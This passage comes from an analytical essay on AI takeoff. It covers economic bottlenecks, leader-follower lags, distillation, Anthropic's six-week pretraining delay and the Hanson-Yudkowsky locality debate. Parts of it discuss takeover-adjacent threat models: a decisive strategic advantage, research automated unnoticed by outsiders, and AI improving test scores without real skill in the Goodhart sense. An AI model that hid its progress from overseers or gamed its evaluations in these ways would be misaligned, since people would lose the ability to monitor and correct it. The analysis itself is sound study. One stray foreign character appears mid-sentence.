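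In this model, total output can never exceed about 11 times physical output. Robots could raise that ceiling by increasing physical output, and each doubling of physical output would double it. Körding and Marinescu expect robots to improve slowly. The average price of an industrial robot, adjusted for inflation, fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, halving about every thirteen years. The price of having AI do a given task has recently halved about every six months. Körding and Marinescu's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy* also reports that manufacturing construction projects worth more than $100 million take 25.6 months on average.

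A reader of that article objected that AI could design better robots and better ways of making them, so physical capacity might grow quickly too. This is a serious gap in the model, which holds physical capital fixed in its main simulations. Past robot prices reflect human engineering, so they may be a poor guide to what AI engineers could do. Kording and Marinescu answer in part that if robots took over most physical work, one could redefine the scarce sector to include only the work that still needed people. If no such work remained, human labour would no longer limit output and, they say, wages would fall to zero, though they consider this unlikely.

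The model takes the growth of AI as given and calculates its effect on output and wages. It does not cover whether scarce physical work would slow AI itself. A laboratory could keep improving its software long after the rest of the economy had stopped gaining much from it.

### Narrow and broad capability

AI may keep getting better at research without becoming more useful elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the broad capability that raises economic output from a narrow capability that can accelerate research on its own.

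For broad capability to also accelerate, it has to keep responding to better algorithms. Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises broad capability by 20%, the next by 10%, the next by 5%, and so on. After ten doublings, the algorithms are 1,024 times as efficient, but broad capability is only 46% higher. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, all ten take less than two years. If AI initially accounted for 5% of economic output, and its contribution grew in line with broad capability, total output would rise by only about 2.3% over that time.

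In this example, research accelerates explosively while the economy barely changes, even without regulators or cautious managers slowing anything down. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible partly because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems.

They admit that the division is too sharp, since better mathematics and programming also have economic value, and some of the progress might eventually spread to work that is harder to check. The impact would vary widely between industries, reaching software firms long before hospitals.

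AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) argues that AI will affect society much as earlier technologies did, unless recursive self-improvement or something similar breaks the pattern. A narrow enough acceleration could break the pattern inside a laboratory while AI still looked like a normal technology to everyone else.

### Customers' money

A laboratory that can't accelerate on a fixed stock of chips needs someone to pay for more. This gives customers some power over it, but the laboratory doesn't need the whole economy to adopt AI. Cunningham and colleagues note that "output" in their model can mean one AI company's revenue instead of GDP. A company too small to drive up the price of chips can turn more revenue into more computing power, and they say this is obviously happening already.

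In April, Anthropic's revenue was running at $30 billion a year, or about 0.1% of American GDP. If it grew tenfold, the company could afford far more compute, but its sales would still be only about 1% of GDP. That growth could come from a minority of heavy users, such as software companies, while most businesses barely changed.

In the model, the feedback from revenue adds to the feedback from better research. By the estimate discussed earlier, the research loop has a little over half the strength it needs to sustain itself. Revenue could make up the difference if an AI model that scored one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index brought in about 7% more revenue, and the laboratory's training compute grew in proportion. The required increase would be smaller if the money also paid for chips to run experiments, and larger if chips became more expensive, as memory has. Cunningham and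 colleagues don't estimate how strongly revenue responds to capability, and they expect these economic loops to be slower than the research loop.

Investors can pay for chips years before customers do, but they expect a return. American GDP is a little over $30 trillion, so the 2.3% productivity gain that American executives expect would be worth roughly $700 billion a year if the whole economy achieved it. Five technology companies planned to spend almost that much on buildings and equipment in 2026. They also earn money from consumers and from other countries, but business customers would keep part of the productivity gain. If the executives are right, investors may eventually become unwilling to fund such rapid expansion. Slow adoption would then slow progress in AI capability as well as growth in output, especially at laboratories that relied on borrowed money or new investors.

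### Learning through use

A laboratory with plenty of money might still lack the experience its AI needs. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research won't quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything, because AI gets good at what it can practise. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An isolated AI might keep improving its test scores without getting better at the work the tests are meant to represent.

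Reed thinks AI has improved so fast at programming because the internet holds an enormous amount of code, which is a record of the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet holds descriptions and advice, but no step-by-step record of someone doing the job and what came of it. Training an AI on these texts is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed's example is the board game Dominion, which has plenty of strategy advice online. Claude can write convincingly about the game but doesn't play it very well.

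He also says that developers currently add many skills one at a time. According to Mechanize, a company that makes training exercises for AI, one engineer may spend a week building an exercise to correct a single weakness in a leading model. He argues that companies wouldn't need to do this if training generalised well. This evidence is suggestive, but it describes how people train AI today, and automated engineers could build such exercises much faster.

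One reply is that future AI will need far less data. People learn to drive in dozens of hours, so a better learning method might need only the records that already exist. Reed answers that many tasks have no useful records, and even a perfect learner can't learn from data that doesn't exist. This is convincing for facts that nobody has written down, such as which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most, but less so for general skills, because people often do well at a new job by applying what they learned in other ones.

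Another reply is that laboratories can simulate the missing experience, as DeepMind did for Go with AlphaGo Zero. Reed objects that researchers can't tell whether an AI is learning the right lessons from a simulation unless they can compare the simulation with reality. Even in programming, he notes, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular test. People's choices are even harder to simulate. The price customers will pay for a new product depends on preferences they may not have formed yet, and a company learns that price by trying to sell the product.

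These objections apply more to some fields than to others. A simulator of an electronic circuit can be very accurate because engineers know the physics and can check it against a few measurements. A simulated election or negotiation is only as accurate as its model of the people involved. Isolated AI might therefore make rapid progress in parts of engineering while remaining bad at politics or managing sales. Recent successes in mathematics don't count against Reed, because a computer can check a proof without any contact with the outside world.

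The strongest reply is that AI may learn how to learn. It wouldn't need to master every job in the laboratory if it could pick up a new one within days. Reed doubts that researchers could develop such a learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on, and he says evolution needed a similar range to produce human learning. But people have learned calculus, aviation and company law, though none of these was among the problems that shaped human evolution. A laboratory could also test a learning method on games, programming languages and scientific problems that the AI had never seen. Such tests wouldn't prove that the AI could run a company, but they would be much better than none.

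Even an excellent learner would have to wait for some results. A drug trial takes months or years however clever its designer is, and a new manager can't know at once whether a reorganisation has worked. Many copies of an AI could gain experience in parallel and share it, so they might need far less calendar time than a person to gain the same amount, but they would still need hospitals, companies and governments to give them access.

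If Reed is right, slow adoption holds back broad AI capability itself, and organisations that hold detailed records of real work have more bargaining power than they realise. He suggests that Europe, with its long experience in science and industry, could benefit from this. But a laboratory could collect the data without waiting for existing companies to adopt its AI, by starting its own businesses and taking over one industry after another. Reed expects this to take a lot of time and money.

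## Do leading projects pull away from the rest?

A laboratory that wants to take over one industry after another has only as much time as its rivals leave it. The lag is the calendar time a follower needs to reach the capability the leader has now. If both double their capability every T months and the follower lags by L months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/T).

If capability doubles every six months and the follower is six months behind, the leader is twice as capable. If the doubling time falls to one month and the follower is still six months behind, the leader is 64 times as capable. To stay within a factor of two, the follower would have to cut its lag to one month.

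| Doubling time | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 1 month | 64 | 8 | 2 |

These factors apply only to the quantity that is doubling. A laboratory with 64 times its rival's research efficiency wouldn't necessarily be 64 times as rich or as well armed, so the formula can't show when a lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage.

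### How copying shortens a lag

A follower can catch up faster by reading the leader's papers, hiring its staff, buying its products or stealing its code. Suppose the follower's own research progresses half as fast as the leader's, and copying closes a tenth of the remaining gap, measured in doublings, each month.

If the leader doubles every six months, it gains a sixth of a doubling each month, while the follower gains a twelfth from its own research. The gap settles at five-sixths of a doubling, where copying makes up the difference. The follower is then five months behind, and the leader is 1.8 times as capable. If the leader doubles every month, the gap settles at five doublings. The follower is still five months behind, but the leader is 32 times as capable.

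Copying twice as fast would halve the lag and reduce the leader's advantage from 32-fold to about 6-fold. Faster progress widens the gap, making takeoff more local, unless copying speeds up too.

Some kinds of copying could speed up. A thief can copy a model in hours, and AI can help engineers reproduce a rival's method. Trade can be just as quick, because a follower can use the leader's model in its own research from the day it goes on sale. But a researcher who changes employers may need months to leave one job and become useful in the next, and a new data centre takes longer still.

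### What makes a race unequal

In "Friendly Teams", Hanson (2008) asked why anyone who dismissed UberTool should worry about a small team of AIs improving itself. The next day, in "Friendliness Factors", he asked more generally what determines how far the best product will surpass the others when several firms compete to make, for example, the next lawnmower or mobile phone.

He listed fifteen factors, including the leaks, shared standards and interdependence discussed earlier. Some of the others make the winner more dominant. Past wins may help a firm win again, and a firm that is first to seize a cheap but valuable resource gains an advantage. Results also vary more when firms work for longer before anyone judges their products. Other factors help losers survive, such as having different niches to serve or owning shares in the winner. With more competitors, the best is closer to the second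 best but further above the average.

Hanson observed that the ancestors of today's life seem to have wiped out every other form of life on Earth. He thought farming and industry had produced less lopsided results mainly because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky gave most weight to a competitor's past wins and to how quickly its output becomes one of its inputs, which he thought explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would gain more from past wins than human teams with good tools would.

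The list has no weights, so nobody can add up the factors to get a forecast. For AI in 2026, some factors suggest that leading projects will pull away from the rest, and others suggest that they won't.

The cost of entry favours concentration. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record. Few newcomers could raise so much. But a rich laboratory's share of the world's computing power grows fairly slowly. A laboratory with a tenth of the world's computing power would need between five and six years to reach half, if it kept gaining on the rest of the world as fast as OpenAI did in 2025.

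Laboratories have also become secretive. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that they rarely share even their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI published its figures in November 2026, and Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief scientist, published Anthropic's on 4 December. Rivals can use these figures to judge how fast a laboratory is improving, but not to learn its methods.

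Ideas still spread between companies through hiring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei on using recruitment to spread responsible practices. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice attracted them, and that those companies then usually become much more interested in it. This is evidence about safety practices rather than technical secrets, but it shows how closely competitors watch what attracts staff. Some competitors also have financial ties. Google, for example, has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic while competing with it.

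Fast-growing revenue helps fund the leading projects. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $30 billion in April 2026 to more than $65 billion by August (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, the源 of these figures, also finds that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and other tasks that produced this growth. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without paying its developer. Fireworks, a company that runs such models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for software developers had handled in late March.

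If cheap models remain good enough for most customers, the leaders will have to cut prices and will have less money for research. They could still charge a lot for work that only the best model can do. This is Hanson's factor of quality sensitivity, and small differences in quality may matter most in AI research.

### How far apart the laboratories are

The International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025 allowed an unusually direct comparison between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each company tested an unreleased model, and both models solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. At least in competition mathematics, neither company had a secret model far ahead of the other's.

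In October 2026, the leading companies were still close in capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, and Google was closer to the top than at any time since February.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the top American laboratories usually stay within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6–12 months.

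Open-weight models are easier for outsiders to measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares their scores with the earlier scores of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) makes a similar comparison for cybersecurity. Earlier in the year, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) averaged the lag over 18 tests.

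| Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon's Ergo, December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| GLM-5.3, cybersecurity only | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Average over 18 tests, June 2026 | just under 5 months | Dborin |

These figures could be too low. A laboratory may use a new model internally for months before selling it, and Chan and colleagues warn that a laboratory could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing. The follower's full lag is then the published figure plus the time the leader had the model before release. If a laboratory uses a model privately for three months before release, a follower 93 days behind the public version is about six months behind the laboratory.

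The measured gap between models also depends on the test. If two models score nearly 100%, the test can't show how far apart they are. Cloutier and colleagues argue that every test belongs to a particular era of AI, so it is a mistake to measure all past models with the same set of tests.

Followers may stay close partly through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. DeepSeek tested the method in January 2025 by training a fairly small model on about 800,000 examples, most of them collected from its much larger R1 model. The small model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same model solved only 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it mainly by trial and error.

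A follower can also distil a rival's model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It is hard to determine how much this helped them. Lambert (2026), in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, discussed whether distillation explains the gap between American and Chinese models, which remains disputed.

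A leader can stop others from distilling its best model by not selling it, but then it loses the revenue. Hanson expected this trade-off to discourage secrecy. It would do so less if a model were worth more to its owner as a researcher than as a product.

### Whether lags are growing

If AI-led research were already helping leaders pull away, lags should be growing. There is little sign of that so far. Dborin found that the lag of open-weight models on one broad index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. But the average lag across 18 tests had stayed almost flat, and Dborin suggested that the broad index might be an incomplete measure because much of the improvement was in coding. On 3 December, Raschka still found a lag of 93 days, close to the roughly three months that Epoch AI had estimated for open-weight models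 in October 2025.

The gap in capability between AI models can grow even if the lag in time stays constant. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling about every 131 days, a model 93 days behind the leader can handle tasks about 60% as long, assuming its lag on this measure is the same as on general tests. If progress became twice as fast and the lag stayed the same, the follower could handle tasks only 37% as long. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, which suggests such a change may have begun.

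The gap between leaders and followers would grow much more in an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues calculate that at ten times the current pace, AI would make a year's worth of today's progress in about five weeks. A follower five months behind would then lack more than four years' worth of today's progress. They add that the spread of technology to other actors could help preserve checks on power, but only if it happened fast enough.

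The rise in AI-led research is too new to properly test whether leading projects pull away. Claude has been leading a growing share of Anthropic's research, yet Google was closer to the top in October than it had been for months. New research may take several months to improve a released model, and Google and OpenAI are automating their research too. If the leading laboratories automate at a similar pace, they could pull away from everyone else while staying close to one another.

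### What a six-week delay costs

Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the main aims were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

How much the laboratory actually loses depends on what happens when training starts again. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities. The laboratory might catch up with where it would otherwise have been and lose nothing in the long run, or it might resume at its old rate and stay the full six weeks behind. AI Impacts expects an outcome between the two.

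The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, puts it very near the first. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, or 5–7% of six weeks. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is low because it assumes that Anthropic's researchers keep looking for better algorithms, running experiments and improving existing models during the six-week delay. When pretraining begins, the new model can benefit from what they discovered in that time. Starting one training run six weeks late therefore sets Anthropic back by an estimated 2–3 days, while stopping all research for six weeks would set it back much more.

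Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout a takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's takeoff model and find that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The total delay can be longer than a single wait because the wait recurs with each new model, but it stays fairly small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

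The exact figures are not very reliable. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the group's update to its model, forecasts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous version did, so the figures can't be accurate to within a day. The comparison between delays is more reliable because it depends mainly on whether research continues.

The effect on the world also depends on Anthropic's rivals. Suppose Anthropic would have been the first to develop a dangerous capability, and nobody else slows down. The world then gains time equal to Anthropic's delay or its lead, whichever is shorter. A three-day delay gains three days if Anthropic leads by a month, but only one if it leads by a day. If another company was going to get there first, the world gains no time. Treating 2–3 days as the delay for the whole world therefore assumes that no rival would develop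 the capability in the meantime.

Rivals might even benefit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses a similar case, in which companies limit how good their pretrained models can be but keep improving their algorithms. Unused discoveries then pile up. A company can use them to catch up quickly once the limit ends, but they may also leak or be stolen, which would speed up its competitors.

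A close race makes a local takeoff less likely, but it gives careful companies less time to pause. Alexander (2026) argues in *Against SURA* that the length of their lead determines how long they can pause before a less careful rival overtakes them. One company might have a lead of six months, or two cooperating companies might have a joint lead of two months. They could use the time for alignment research with their most advanced systems. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and would probably require an international agreement.

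Companies can also choose to give up part of a lead. Amodei says Anthropic has done so "at many points", though Mowshowitz replies that it has done so only some of the time. Yudkowsky had added this possibility to Hanson's list, noting that competitors who don't want to be dominant probably won't be.

### Who predicted better in 2008?

The present closeness of the race looks more like what Hanson expected than what Yudkowsky did. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay from 2023, checks several predictions from their debate and its follow-ups between 2008 and 2013. For each one, its author asks whose readers would have been less surprised by what happened. Only some of the predictions concern whether a takeoff would be local:

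| Yudkowsky's side of the question | Who did better, according to the essay | Relevance to locality |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky | None |
| AI will come before software copies of brains | Yudkowsky, so far | Little |
| AIs won't easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson | Direct |
| Improvements to one AI won't help others much | Hanson | Direct |
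| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Indirect |
| Human knowledge matters little compared with the right architecture | Unclear, perhaps Hanson | Indirect |

The essay concludes that Hanson probably did a little better overall. His advantage is larger on predictions about locality, because Yudkowsky's clearest wins are on other topics.

Computing power affects whether a takeoff is local, because an AI that needs little of it could take off unnoticed in somebody's basement. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps one from 1996. But the computing power used in leading training runs doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, a roughly 65,000-fold increase. An AI company now has to buy or rent many chips, which gives suppliers and governments a chance to notice.

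The verdict on improvements is fairly secure, because a better version of the transformer can help with text, speech and images, and any company that learns about it can use it. The verdict on exchanging knowledge is more doubtful. The essay points out that engineers can combine two versions of an image generator by averaging their weights, and can reuse part of one model in another. One reader objected that such averaging seemed peculiar to image generators, and thought two language models could hardly learn from each other except by training on each other's answers. Another reader also sided with Yudkowsky, because developers mostly train new systems from scratch instead of reusing old ones.

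The first reader's exception has turned out to be important. Training on another model's answers is called distillation, and a follower can do it without understanding how the leader's model works inside. Yudkowsky may have been right that AIs would find it hard to exchange their internal concepts, but followers can still acquire many of the leader's abilities through distillation. They need access to the leader's answers, though, so they can't distill a model that its owner keeps entirely private.

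The second reader summarized the debate differently. He thought Yudkowsky had clearly done better on the generality of AI systems and on how soon powerful AI might arrive, and Hanson on the importance of computing power, on huge investment, and on large projects selling their products to the world. These last three features make an unnoticed takeoff by a small group less likely, but they don't prevent one of the large projects from outgrowing the rest.

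The essay also covers only predictions that could be checked by 2023, before AI did much AI research. Yudkowsky's main prediction, which nobody has yet been able to test, was about what would happen once AI could improve itself with little outside help.
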